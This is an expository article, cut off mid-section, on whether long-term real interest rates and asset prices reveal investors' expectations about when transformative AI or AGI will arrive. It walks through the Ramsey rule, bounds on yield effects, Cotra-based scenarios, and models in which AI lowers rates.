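# Interest rates and asset prices as evidence about when AGI will arrive

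## Real interest rates, asset prices and the question put to them

Economists and AI forecasters use interest rates and asset prices as one source of evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, will arrive. Most forecasts of its date come from surveys of researchers or from trends in computing power. Bond prices differ because anyone who buys a thirty-year bond is betting money on what the next thirty years will look like. On 10 January 2023 three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, published *AGI and the EMH* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. They argued that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, for good or ill, and that actual rates were low. Much of the research since then extends or challenges that argument, and all of it relies on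 a handful of ideas from finance.

### Bonds and their yields

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The issuer, often a government, promises fixed payments on fixed dates, and the buyer pays a price today for that promise. The simplest kind, a zero-coupon bond, makes a single payment at the end. Take one that pays $100 in ten years. An investor who buys it for $82.03 earns 2 percent a year, because $82.03 growing at 2 percent for ten years comes to $100. That yearly return is the bond's yield. If *P* is the price per dollar of final payment and *h* the number of years, then

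yield = *P*^(−1/*h*) − 1

If investors come to want 5 percent a year for ten-year loans, the price has to drop to $61.39, because the final payment is still $100. Price and yield always move in opposite directions, and the SEC, the US securities regulator, warns in its *Investor Bulletin* that this is true even of US Treasury bonds. The effect grows with the length of the loan. A promise of $100 in thirty years costs $55.21 at a yield of 2 percent and $23.14 at 5 percent. The same change in yield lowers the price of the ten-year bond by a quarter and that of the thirty-year bond by 58 percent.

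Long bonds also matter to the AGI question because a central bank has much less control over the thirty-year interest rate than over rates for the next few months. The thirty-year yield depends mostly on the short-term rates investors expect over the whole period, plus the extra return they require for tying up their money that long (the term premium).

### Real yields and TIPS

The yields above are nominal, meaning they are not adjusted for inflation. If a bond yields 4 percent and prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, the lender's purchasing power grows by only about 1.5 percent a year, which is the real yield. The argument about AGI concerns real yields, since nominal yields can rise simply because investors expect higher inflation.

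In 1997, the U.S. Treasury first issued bonds that protect investors against inflation, according to its *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*. An auction fixes the interest rate on each new issue, and the Treasury then adjusts the principal, the sum on which it pays interest, in line with the consumer price index. If prices rise by 3 percent, the principal on $1,000 of TIPS at 1.5 percent rises to $1,030, and the yearly interest is $15.45 instead of $15. Because the payments keep pace with prices, the yield on TIPS is a real yield.

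If the ordinary ten-year Treasury yields 4 percent and the ten-year TIPS yields 1.5 percent, the 2.5-point gap is the inflation rate at which both would earn the same, and analysts read it as a rough forecast of inflation. It is rough because the gap also reflects the compensation that holders of ordinary bonds want for the risk of unexpected inflation, and the fact that TIPS are harder to sell quickly. Chow and colleagues concede that yields on inflation-linked bonds are imperfect measures of real rates, but use them because the alternative is to estimate past inflation expectations with a statistical model. That seems right here, because the effect they are looking for is several percentage points.

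Real yields can also be negative. In the autumn of 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4 percent. A buyer who holds it until it matures will get back, after inflation, about 30 pence for each pound lent. Few people would probably accept those terms if they expected either great wealth or the end of humanity before 2071, and this is roughly the intuition behind the 2023 post.

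### Prices as discounted payments

Every asset price obeys the same arithmetic as the bond. Investors take the payments they expect, mark each one down for the wait and the risk, and add up the results. In the notation that Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, take from standard theory, the price today of a payment *Y* at a future date is

price = *E*[*M* × *Y*]

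where *E* stands for the expected value and *M*, the stochastic discount factor, is the weight investors put today on a dollar that reaches them in a given future state of the world. A price can therefore change because investors revise the payments they expect or because they revise the discount.

Faster growth can raise both a company's expected dividends and the return investors want, and these push its share price in opposite directions, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $5 next year, the dividend grows by 2 percent a year for ever, and investors want a return of 7 percent. The share is worth 5 ÷ (0.07 − 0.02), or $100. Now suppose investors learn that AI will speed up the whole economy, and they expect the dividend to grow by 4 percent instead. If the return they want also rises to 9 percent, the share is still worth $100, and if it rises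 to 10 percent, the share falls to about $83. An investor who fears extinction will also pay less for the share, whatever the company's prospects. For these reasons, Chow and colleagues don't use share prices as a gauge of AI timelines.

A safe bond has a known payment, so its price changes only when the discount factor changes. Andrews and Farboodi want to measure how AI news changes the discount factor, so they look mainly at government bonds. Their method works only if the bonds are safe. Greek bonds, for example, had high yields during the country's depression because lenders feared default, not because they expected rapid growth.

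### The efficient market hypothesis

Inferring from low yields that AGI is far off also requires assuming that investors as a group are well informed. This assumption usually takes the form of the efficient market hypothesis (the EMH in the post's title), which holds that prices already incorporate the available public information, so nobody can expect to make money reliably by trading on it. The reasoning is that a trader who knows an asset is too cheap keeps buying it until its price rises enough that it no longer looks cheap.

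The hypothesis allows prices to be wrong. Chow and colleagues call the current price of a security "almost certainly wrong" but claim that nobody knows in which direction. The hypothesis also allows some investors to make a fortune, and all of them to miss an event for which there was no public evidence.

Market efficiency also cannot be tested on its own. To show that a price is wrong, an economist needs a theory of the right price, and if the market price differs from it, either the market or the theory may be wrong. Eugene Fama set out this joint hypothesis problem in 1970. It affects the whole debate about AGI and interest rates, because any theory of the right interest rate just before AGI is necessarily untested.

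To support a strong presumption that markets are efficient, Chow and colleagues retell a story about the economist Armen Alchian. After the announcement of American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the share price of lithium producers rose by 461 percent, while those of producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. Alchian inferred that the bombs contained lithium, which was secret, and his employer, the RAND Corporation, suppressed his paper. But the story concerns a few small companies and a fact that insiders already knew, whereas no insider knows when AGI will arrive. Chow and colleagues list tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons among the work still to do.

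### The argument of January 2023

According to the post, people who expect to be much richer, or dead, have little reason to save, and when lenders are scarce they can charge more. At the end of 2022 the American thirty-year real yield stood at 1.6 percent, after averaging 0.7 percent over the year. Chow and colleagues drew two possible conclusions. Either investors are right, and transformative AI is unlikely in the next thirty to fifty years, or investors are badly wrong, and anyone who knows better can profit by betting that real rates will rise, or can borrow cheaply now and spend the money on something useful, such as AI safety research. They leaned towards the first conclusion and thought the evidence was clearest against expecting transformative AI within ten years. They presented their argument as one of several models a forecaster should weigh.

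They estimate the size of the possible mistake. When yields rise by one percentage point, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration, which for a zero-coupon bond is about the number of years it has left. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries with an average duration of four years. If yields ought to be three points higher, as the authors' model implied for one influential forecast of AI timelines, those bonds were overpriced by 12 percent, or about $2 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years left account for slightly more than half of that sensitivity, which gives the authors' figure of $1 trillion. This rule of thumb exaggerates the effect of large moves. It implies a loss of about 90 percent on the thirty-year bond in the example above, which in fact lost 58 percent. The authors say that a careful estimate would correct for this. Even half of $1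 trillion would be an enormous sum for professional investors to overlook.

In November 2023 the same three economists turned the post into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). Following the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, they describe transformative AI as technology that affects the human trajectory at least as profoundly as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They then split it into two cases that economists can model. They define aligned transformative AI as technology that makes global GDP grow by more than 30 percent a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction.

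Both definitions set a high bar, and many important outcomes would meet neither. AI that doubled the growth rate to 5 or 6 percent would be the biggest economic event in generations and still fall short, as would AI that took control of the world but left people alive. Yields are therefore evidence about AI's effects more than about its invention. An investor could be certain of AGI by 2035, expect regulation and slow construction to hold growth to 4 percent, and see little wrong with a real yield of 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues regard this distinction as unimportant for their purposes, because they find it plausible that AI able to do every cognitive task would speed up growth dramatically. For a reader who doubts that, low yields are evidence against explosive growth and much weaker evidence against AGI. Andrews and Farboodi use a looser definition, a large and sustained impact on living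 standards, which suits their aim of detecting whether investors take the idea seriously at all.

Other forecasters soon used the argument, not always carefully. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) calls a one-year real interest rate of 1.2 percent, from May of that year, "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next twenty years. But a one-year rate covers only one year, so by the post's reasoning it would hardly move if everyone expected AGI in 2035. The relevant figure is the thirty-year real rate, which the paper gives as 1.6 percent on the same day.

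### Where critics disagree

Some economists think AGI may lower real interest rates, not raise them as the theory predicts. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, carries the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which AI automates most labour, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, and the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Roughly, the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds do worse. Another post on the blog, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The kind of growth matters because in some models, as Andrews and Farboodi note, growth through an increasing variety of goods is compatible with flat or falling real yields.

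Others accept the theory but question whether investors have considered transformative AI or could bet on it. One reader of the 2023 post wrote that traders' heads do not contain "any probability for transformative AI at all", so bond prices contain no information about it. Another replied that the money at stake gives people a strong reason to estimate a probability they have ignored. A third pointed out that traders who expect transformative AI may still find it hard to bet on, since someone at Jane Street, a large trading firm, would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars to bet on interest rates over several years.

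The argument may also have been sound when it appeared, with the numbers having changed since. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, describes a half-century decline in the natural rate of interest (the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed), followed by a sharp recent rise in market real rates that may mark a turn. It is unclear whether AI contributed to that rise. Chow and colleagues attribute the increase of about two percentage points during 2022 to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. At the end of March 2026, when he recorded Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

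No single kind of evidence settles all of this. Historical data can show whether real yields have tended to be high before periods of fast growth, and studies of people who learn that they may die early can show whether they save less. Both are evidence about the direction of the effect on yields, but neither includes anything like 30 percent growth, and real yields in the data that Chow and colleagues collected never went above 5 percent. The prices investors paid during earlier technological revolutions are evidence of how far ahead investors can see. Surveys and portfolios of professional investors can help show whether they have thought about AGI and rejected it or never thought about it, which prices cannot reveal. Household behaviour matters because the theory is ultimately about saving. If people who firmly expect AGI within ten years keep paying into their pensions as before, yields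 could stay low however many such people there are.

Because many things affect the level of a yield, event studies compare price moves around chosen dates with moves at other times. Andrews and Farboodi apply this method to 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025 and find that long-term yields fell around them. Under the 2023 theory, the fall means investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, but under Maresca's theory it could mean the opposite.

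## Why expected transformative AI should raise real interest rates

The 2023 theory starts from every saver's choice between spending a dollar now and lending it to spend the proceeds later. The interest rate is the reward for waiting. Economists' standard formula for the rate at which people are content to wait takes a few lines to derive.

### One dollar now or one dollar later

A woman who spends $50,000 this year can lend one more dollar at a real interest rate *r* and receive 1 + *r* dollars next year. Her decision depends partly on her patience. Most people value a pleasure next year slightly less than the same pleasure today, and Chow and colleagues set this yearly discount rate, ρ (rho), at 1 percent. Her decision also depends on *m*, the chance that she will die before she is repaid, and on how much she will be spending next year. An extra dollar is worth less to a richer person,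 and θ (theta) measures how fast its value falls as spending rises. If θ is 1, doubling her spending halves the value of an extra dollar, and if θ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

She goes on lending as long as the dollars she will get back are worth more to her than the dollar she hands over. Every dollar she lends leaves her a little poorer today and a little richer next year, so the next one is a slightly worse bargain, and eventually she stops. If her spending grows at a yearly rate *g*, she stops when

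1 + *r* = (1 + ρ) × (1 + *g*)^θ ÷ (1 − *m*)

With small numbers, multiplying comes to nearly the same thing as adding, which gives the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + *m* + θ*g*

The 2023 post includes the risk of death in ρ. Keeping *m* separate makes it easier to see that extinction and growth enter the formula in the same way.

The reasoning so far covers one person facing a given interest rate, but the market rate depends on everyone making the same calculation at once. If they all expect to be richer next year, they all want to borrow at the old rate, but there is nobody to borrow from, because the economy as a whole cannot consume next year's output now. The rate has to rise until people are content to spend roughly what the economy currently produces. Chow and colleagues explicitly simplify the problem by holding the path of consumption fixed and working out which interest rate is consistent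 with it.

Suppose ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1, and there is no risk of death. If the woman's spending grows by 2 percent, to $51,000, the rule gives *r* = 1 + 2 = 3 percent. If it grows by 30 percent, to $65,000, the rule gives *r* = 1 + 30 = 31 percent (31.3 with the exact formula). With 30 percent growth, an extra dollar next year is worth only 77 cents of today's money to her, even before she discounts for impatience, so she will lend only at a very high interest rate.

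The risk of extinction has the same effect on saving for a different reason. The post gives the example of someone who sees a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year and expects her income to stay the same if it survives. At an interest rate of zero, she would want to borrow $10, because there is a 50 percent chance she will never have to repay it. She is indifferent to borrowing only at a rate of 100 percent, when she would owe $20 if she survives. A smaller risk adds roughly its own size to the rate, so a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction raises it by about five percentage points.

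According to the paper, economists usually choose values equivalent to a θ between 0.5 and 5. Growth of 30 percent implies an interest rate of 16 percent if θ is 0.5 and 61 percent if θ is 2. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but even 16 percent is more than three times the highest real yield in the paper's data.

The rule applies over whatever period a bond covers. If everyone knew that growth would stay at 2 percent for twenty years and then run at 30 percent for ten, the twenty-year yield would still be 3 percent, but the thirty-year yield would already be nearly 12 percent. Chow and colleagues therefore argue that a bond's yield depends on how much people will be consuming by the time it pays out, regardless of whether AI takes off slowly or suddenly.

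Over short periods, high real rates can go with weak growth. When a central bank raises its rate, prices and wages take time to adjust, so the real rate rises, people put off spending, and growth weakens. Over decades, prices and wages have time to adjust, and the effect of expected growth on the interest rate dominates. The paper therefore tests only long-term rates.

Interest rates depend on the demand for loans as well as on saving. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin says that companies expecting high returns from AI borrow to build data centres, and he mentions a bond issue by Meta of about $27 billion. This borrowing also pushes rates up. But a company can borrow on that scale because it expects a good profit, without expecting anything like 30 percent growth, so this borrowing makes high rates weaker evidence that investors expect transformative AI.

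### What an uncertain date does to a yield

Nobody knows whether or when transformative AI will arrive, and this uncertainty greatly changes the predicted yield. Suppose investors see an even chance that growth will be 30 percent a year for the next thirty years, and otherwise expect 2 percent. People would end up about 2,600 times richer than today in the boom and 1.8 times richer in the ordinary future. The average is about 1,300 times richer, which is equivalent to growth of 27 percent a year. Putting that growth rate into the Ramsey rule gives a thirty-year yield of 28 percent, but the correct yield is 5.4 percent.

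A bond's price depends on how much a dollar will be worth to people, averaged across possible futures, not on their average wealth. After thirty years of boom, a dollar is worth 1/2,600 of what it is worth today (with θ at 1), while in the ordinary future it is still worth more than half. The boom therefore adds almost nothing to what investors will pay. If it has a 50% chance of happening, a bond that pays $100 in thirty years sells for about $20.50 instead of $41. Halving the price over that long a term adds only a couple of percentage points to the yearly return.

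Finance textbooks express the same point with risk-neutral probabilities, which adjust the probability of each possible future for how much investors would value a dollar in it. In this example, investors believe a boom has a 50 percent probability, but its risk-neutral probability is below 0.1 percent. Anyone who read the risk-neutral probability as a forecast would wrongly conclude that investors think a boom is very unlikely.

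It is possible to put a ceiling on the effect. Suppose that transformative AI has probability *p* by year *T* and that a dollar is worth nothing at all once it has arrived. Andrews and Farboodi describe two ways in which that could happen. After extinction nobody is left to spend the money, and in an economy of complete abundance nobody needs it. Finance theory normally rules out a value of zero, because it means that an investor could obtain for nothing a payment that arrives only in those futures. For money that nobody can use, though, nothing seems the right price. The bond then loses at most a share *p* of its value, and its yield rises by at most

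−ln(1 − *p*) ÷ *T*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For *p* = 50 percent and thirty years, this is 0.693 ÷ 30, or 2.3 percentage points. (Yields with yearly compounding come out slightly higher, which is why the example above rose by 2.4.) Other cases look like this, in percentage points:

| Chance of transformative AI before the bond pays out | 10-year bond | 20-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
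| 10% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 13.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 |

If investors were 90 percent sure of transformative AI within thirty years, the thirty-year yield would rise by less than 8 points. The 28-point jump from 3 to 31 percent happens only if they are certain of a boom that starts immediately. As long as there is some chance of an ordinary future, in which the $100 will be useful, people will pay something for the bond, which limits how far its price can fall and its yield can rise.

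The formula can also be used to infer a probability from a yield. If AI accounts for one percentage point of a thirty-year yield, investors must give transformative AI a probability of at least about 26 percent by year thirty. For a ten-year bond, one point implies at least about 9.5 percent by year ten. These are minimums because the dollar may keep some of its value after AI arrives, and the probability would then have to be higher to produce the same rise. Thirty-year yields also change little across the range of probabilities where many forecasters disagree. Raising the probability from 20 to 30 percent adds less than half a point, and ordinary events can move yields by far more, as they did in 2022.

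A harder problem is that nobody can observe what yields would be if investors had never heard of AGI. If expectations about AI contributed nothing to the thirty-year yield of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, investors gave transformative AI no weight. If the yield would have been zero without those expectations, roughly where it stood that March, then 1.6 percent is consistent with investors giving transformative AI at least a 38 percent chance of arriving by 2052. The yield alone can't show which is right, so the case for attributing the rise to inflation, war and central banks rests on evidence from outside the bond market.

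More moderate outcomes are even harder to detect. An even chance that growth will be 5 percent instead of 2 percent for the next thirty years adds a little over one percentage point to the thirty-year yield. Halperin acknowledged in March 2026, when the thirty-year real rate was 2.75 percent, that it would be hard to infer 5 percent growth from interest rates, and that the evidence rules out only the most extreme scenario over a short horizon.

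Uncertainty can even reverse the sign. For the case where growth varies around its average in a bell-shaped way (lognormally, strictly), the paper gives a version of the rule with an extra term:

*r* = ρ + *m* + θ*g* − ½θ² × Var

Var is the variance of growth, and the term has a minus sign because people save more when they fear a bad year, which is called precautionary saving. If AI news raises expected growth by one percentage point but also makes growth less predictable, the interest rate can still fall. With θ at 1, it falls if the standard deviation of yearly growth rises from almost nothing to more than about 14 percentage points. With θ at 2, the threshold is about 10 points. That is far more than a rich country experiences in normal times, but not obviously more than it would experience during an industrial revolution compressed into a few years. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that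 a shock which raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in others has no definite effect on the rate.

### Cotra's timeline in the standard model

To see what a specific forecast implies, Chow and colleagues used the probabilities of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when computing power would match that of the human brain. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050 in her 2020 study and 2040 in a 2022 update. Chow and colleagues smoothed the 2022 figures into a yearly probability of 2 percent until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. These yearly probabilities compound to about 45 percent by 2043 and 63 percent by 2052.

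They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15 percent chance of being unaligned and causing extinction, which was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If the AI was aligned, growth would jump to 30 percent a year. Without transformative AI, growth would stay at 1.8 percent. As before, ρ was 1 percent and θ was 1.

With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8 percent at every horizon. With Cotra's probabilities, the thirty-year rate is 5.9 percent, about three points higher. The largest possible increase for a probability of 63 percent is about 3.5 points with yearly compounding. Because the increase is already close to that ceiling, raising the chance of extinction from 0 to 100 percent moves the thirty-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. A dollar thirty years from now is worth almost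 nothing to most people in an aligned boom and nothing to people who have died, so the bond's price is almost the same in both cases. Investors who disagree completely about whether AI will be safe can therefore roughly agree about the yield.

Different timelines matter much more. Scaling Cotra's numbers to match the Future Fund's median estimate, a 20 percent chance by 2043, raises the thirty-year rate by 1.1 points. Scaling them to another of the fund's published estimates, a 10 percent chance, raises it by 0.5. Adding a 20 percent chance of permanent economic stagnation by 2053 reduces the effect of Cotra's timeline to 2.1 points, because stagnation makes future dollars more valuable.

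The paper acknowledges a flaw in its model, which gives a rate of 2.8 percent without AI, well above the actual 1.6 percent. It attributes the gap to the model's simplicity, since a model with precautionary saving would give a lower rate, and relies instead on the difference between the scenarios with and without AI. This is reasonable if whatever lowers the rate does not also shrink the difference. The paper concludes that investors did not expect Cotra's timeline or any shorter one. For the longer timelines, the half-point and one-point effects are too small to support a similar conclusion.

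The post's strongest claim is that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of zero to ten years. In its model, a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2027, with the same yearly probability afterwards, raised the thirty-year rate by 13 percentage points. A 50 percent chance by 2032 raised it by 6.5 points. These results depend heavily on the constant yearly probability, which implies a 98 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052 in the five-year case and about 88 percent in the ten-year case. Plenty of people could instead believe that the current approach to AI will either succeed within a decade or stall for a generation. An investor who gave even odds to success by 2032 and expected none in the following twenty years would add at most 2.3 points to the thirty-year yield.

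The claim survives this objection when applied to shorter bonds. Under the post's assumptions, a 50 percent chance of transformative AI spread evenly over ten years raises the ten-year yield by nearly five points. The increase is smaller than the 6.9 points in the table because a boom that begins in the eighth or ninth year has not had time to make extra money nearly worthless. The ten-year real yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. If investors then saw a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, the yield would otherwise have been below −3 percent, which is very hard to believe. The 2022 yields could not rule out a 10 percent chance within ten years, because that would add at most about one point.

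### Whether the result depends on the model

The calculations above use a representative agent, a single household that stands for the whole economy. People differ in their incomes, debts and luck, so Chow and colleagues check whether the result holds in two other families of models.

In incomplete-markets models, people face risks they cannot fully insure against, such as losing a job, and may be unable to borrow as much as they want. In a benchmark case from economist Iván Werning, the interest rate obeys the Ramsey rule minus a constant. The constant reflects the worries of whoever most wants to save, and lowers the level of the rate without changing how much the rate rises with growth. If those personal risks get better or worse with the economy, the formula is more complicated, but higher future consumption still raises the rate if everything else stays the same. It is unclear whether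 everything else would stay the same if AI automated most jobs.

In overlapping-generations models, young people earn and save, and old people live off their savings. If people live for two periods and θ is 1, the interest rate again rises one-for-one with growth, but it also depends on population growth and capital's share of income. A higher risk of death raises the rate in all of these models.

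The paper then varies people's preferences and how far ahead they look. In models with recursive preferences, which separate dislike of risk from the wish to spread spending over time, only the wish to spread spending determines how growth affects the rate. Habits make more of a difference. If people compare their spending with their own past spending, growth still raises the rate, but if they care only about how they compare with their neighbours, it does not, because a boom that lifts everyone equally makes nobody feel richer. Growth also fails to raise the rate if AI brings a constant stream of new products that keep an extra dollar as valuable as ever. In both cases the prospect of extinction would still raise rates, so low yields would still be evidence that the market does not expect extinction, even if they were not evidence about a boom.

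The paper argues that short-sighted consumers are less of a problem as long as professional investors can see ahead. Its June 2026 version, now called *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, has an appendix that lists certain habit models, short-sighted consumers and new goods as exceptions to the link between growth and real rates, as Andrews and Farboodi report. The paper's claim is thus narrower than the claim in the 2023 post, which said that explosive growth would raise real rates "under every mainstream economic model".

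Competition for wealth before AI is invented would make the rise larger. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will move income from workers to the owners of AI systems, and that each household's share of the automated labour will depend on its wealth on the day of the invention. Households therefore accept a lower rental return on capital to secure a larger share. Interest rates on one-year loans still rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. In his 2026 model, which changes who gains from AI and who sets the price of bonds, the safe rate falls instead.

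Chow and colleagues had considered unequal gains from the start. If only a small elite in Silicon Valley expects enormous wealth, everyone else may go on saving as before, and yields may hardly move. They replied that economy-wide growth of 30 percent could not happen without benefiting most people. This seems more like a political hope than an economic result. They also argued that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth, so the elite's reluctance to save would dominate. The second argument works only if the people who expect to gain from AI are also the people whose saving determines the yield on safe government bonds.

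## Models in which transformative AI lowers interest rates

The 2023 theory rests on one expectation, that an extra dollar will be worth less to people after transformative AI arrives than it is today. People who expect it to be worth more will try to save more, and if enough of them do so, interest rates fall. Economists have described several worlds in which this happens even though AI makes the economy grow fast. In some, new products are so good that rich people still want more money. In others, workers expect to lose their wages. (A separate explanation for falling Treasury yields, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that growth would bring the government more tax revenue.)

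### Products that keep a dollar valuable

The 2025 Marginal Revolution post that objects to treating all growth as the same quotes Nicholas Decker, who gives the example of televisions, which have become both cheaper and much better. He argues that if AI improves products without changing their prices, a dollar will buy more pleasure in the future than it does now, so people will want to save more. Falling interest rates and high saving could then be the first signs of AGI.

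Whether better products lower interest rates depends on θ, the speed at which an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If a household spends the same amount every year and everything it buys becomes twice as good, an extra dollar buys twice as much, but the household needs it less because it gets twice as much from the dollars it already spends. These effects cancel when θ is 1. When θ is 2, an extra dollar is worth half what it was, so the household wants to save less. It wants to save more only if θ is below 1. The usual range of θ is 0.5 to 5, so better versions of familiar products lower the interest rate only near the bottom of that range.

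Decker's argument is stronger for products that meet needs nobody could meet before at any price. A retired couple with two houses may have little use for more money until someone sells a treatment that adds ten healthy years to their lives. If such products raise the value of an extra dollar by *n* percent a year, the Ramsey rule becomes

*r* = ρ + *m* + θ*g* − *n*

With θ at 1, new products would have to make an extra dollar 5 percent more valuable every year to cancel the effect of 5 percent growth on interest rates, and about 30 percent more valuable every year to cancel the effect of 30 percent growth. New products could therefore offset a moderate acceleration in growth more easily than an explosive one, although an AI that sped up growth that much would presumably speed up invention too.

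A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* replied with the impression that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar but have not reversed it. The commenter concludes that we cannot infer what investors believe about AGI from interest rates alone, but that a low rate is still evidence that most investors do not expect AGI soon. Chow and colleagues are probably right to treat new goods as an exception, because nobody has shown that they are the normal case.

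### Saving against a worse future

The Ramsey rule's precautionary term, −½θ² × Var, lowers the interest rate, as the example of the woman who spends $50,000 a year shows. When she was sure of 2 percent growth and θ was 1, she would lend at 3 percent. If AI gives her a 90 percent chance of spending 12 percent more next year and a 10 percent chance of spending half as much, her expected growth rises to 5.8 percent, but she will lend at as little as 0.6 percent. An extra dollar in the bad case would be worth twice as much to her as it is today, so she wants to save for it. If θ were 2, that dollar would be worth four times as much, and she would accept a rate of almost −10 percent.

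The earlier thresholds of 14 and 10 points, at which bell-shaped uncertainty cancels one extra point of growth, come from a simple formula. The standard deviation has to reach the square root of 2 × (the rise in growth) ÷ θ, if it starts close to zero. In percentage points:

| Rise in average yearly growth | Standard deviation that cancels it, θ = 1 | Standard deviation that cancels it, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
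| 1 (from 2% to 3%) | 14 | 10 |
| 3 (from 2% to 5%) | 24 | 17 |
| 9 (from 2% to 11%) | 42 | 30 |
| 28 (from 2% to 30%) | 75 | 53 |

Yearly swings in people's spending would have to be implausibly large to cancel the effect of explosive growth on interest rates. In the bottom row, with θ at 1, spending would fall by more than a third in about one year out of six.

Uncertainty about the average growth rate over a bond's whole life lowers its yield far more than year-to-year uncertainty does, because good and bad years tend to offset each other while a wrong guess about the average compounds. For a thirty-year bond, the variance of that average is multiplied by thirty, so with θ at 1 a standard deviation of only 2.6 percentage points is enough to cancel the effect of a one-point rise in expected growth. An investor could easily be that unsure about average growth over the next thirty years.

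But a bell curve also includes futures in which people end up poorer than they would have been without AI, and the result depends on those futures. If people were sure that AI would not make them poorer, uncertainty could not push yields below their old level, because a dollar would not be worth more in any future than it would have been without AI. Uncertainty could still make the rise much smaller, as in the earlier example, where an even chance of 30 percent growth lifted the thirty-year yield only from 3 to 5.4 percent.

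Precautionary saving lowers rates only if people fear that AI will make them poorer. A whole country is unlikely to become poorer during a boom, short of a war or some other disaster, but an individual worker easily could by losing her job.

### Workers who can buy only safe assets

People save more when they cannot insure their incomes. *General equilibrium in a heterogeneous-agent incomplete-market economy with many consumption goods* (2019) proves that riskier incomes lower the interest rate in an economy with many goods and incomplete insurance, provided people can fairly easily replace one product with another. How this affects AGI forecasts depends on whether AI makes incomes riskier, as it might for people who live on wages.

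In Maresca's 2026 model, transformative AI lowers the safe interest rate to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares, rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. The effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity, even when Maresca assumes that companies adopt AI very quickly.

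According to a passage of the paper quoted in The Breakdown's financial newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher*, people who live on their wages and cannot invest in risky assets "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They put these savings into safe assets, the only ones open to them, and the extra demand raises the price of those assets and lowers their yield.

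Workers and shareholders who agree about when transformative AI will arrive can still require very different interest rates to lend, because they expect it to affect their own spending in opposite ways. Suppose that transformative AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving each year, about the yearly probability in Cotra's timeline, and that everyone's spending otherwise grows by 2 percent a year. With ρ at 1 percent and θ again at 1, a worker whose spending AI would halve is willing to lend at about −0.1 percent, while a shareholder whose spending it would raise by 30 percent requires 3.7 percent. With θ at 2, the worker's rate falls to −4 percent and the shareholder's rises to 6.3 percent.

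At any interest rate between −0.1 and 3.7 percent, workers want to lend and shareholders want to borrow. If shareholders can borrow freely and have most of the wealth, they will keep borrowing until the rate is close to 3.7 percent. If banks limit their borrowing, or if they are afraid to borrow because their shares may crash, workers' savings will push the rate down. In Maresca's results, the safe rate is near zero and the equity premium is above 20 percent, so shareholders could borrow at almost no interest to buy shares that they expect to return more than 20 percent a year. Only the risk of those shares, or a limit on borrowing, can keep them from borrowing more.

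Investors in this economy expect a boom, but it shows up in the expected return on shares instead of the yield on safe bonds. Anyone who looked only at bonds would wrongly conclude that investors expected nothing unusual.

Real bond markets may not work like this. People who live on their wages and own no shares usually have few savings, so they would have to save far more to affect a market that includes pension funds, insurers and central banks. Many of them could also buy shares as protection if they were frightened enough. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a paper written by AI agents, treats high AI share prices as partly the cost of this protection. Workers who bought shares instead of bonds would weaken the downward pressure on the safe rate, as would a government that promised to replace lost wages.

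The 11 percent growth in Maresca's model is also well below the 30 percent that Chow and colleagues require for aligned transformative AI. Faster growth would not necessarily overturn his result. Workers who own no assets benefit from growth only through wages, lower prices or public spending, and they may not benefit through wages if AI has taken over their work.

### A race to own capital

Maresca (2025) starts from the same fear of losing wages and concludes that interest rates would rise steeply. In this model, a household's share of the AI's work depends on how much capital it owns when the AI is invented, and a parameter, λ, sets how strongly capital affects that share. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital than average gets 10 percent more of the AI's work. If λ is 2, it gets 21 percent more. The total amount of work is fixed, so a household can gain only if others lose,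 and everyone rushes to buy capital beforehand. Since all households are identical, none of them gets ahead. Maresca compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each household acts sensibly and all of them end up worse off.

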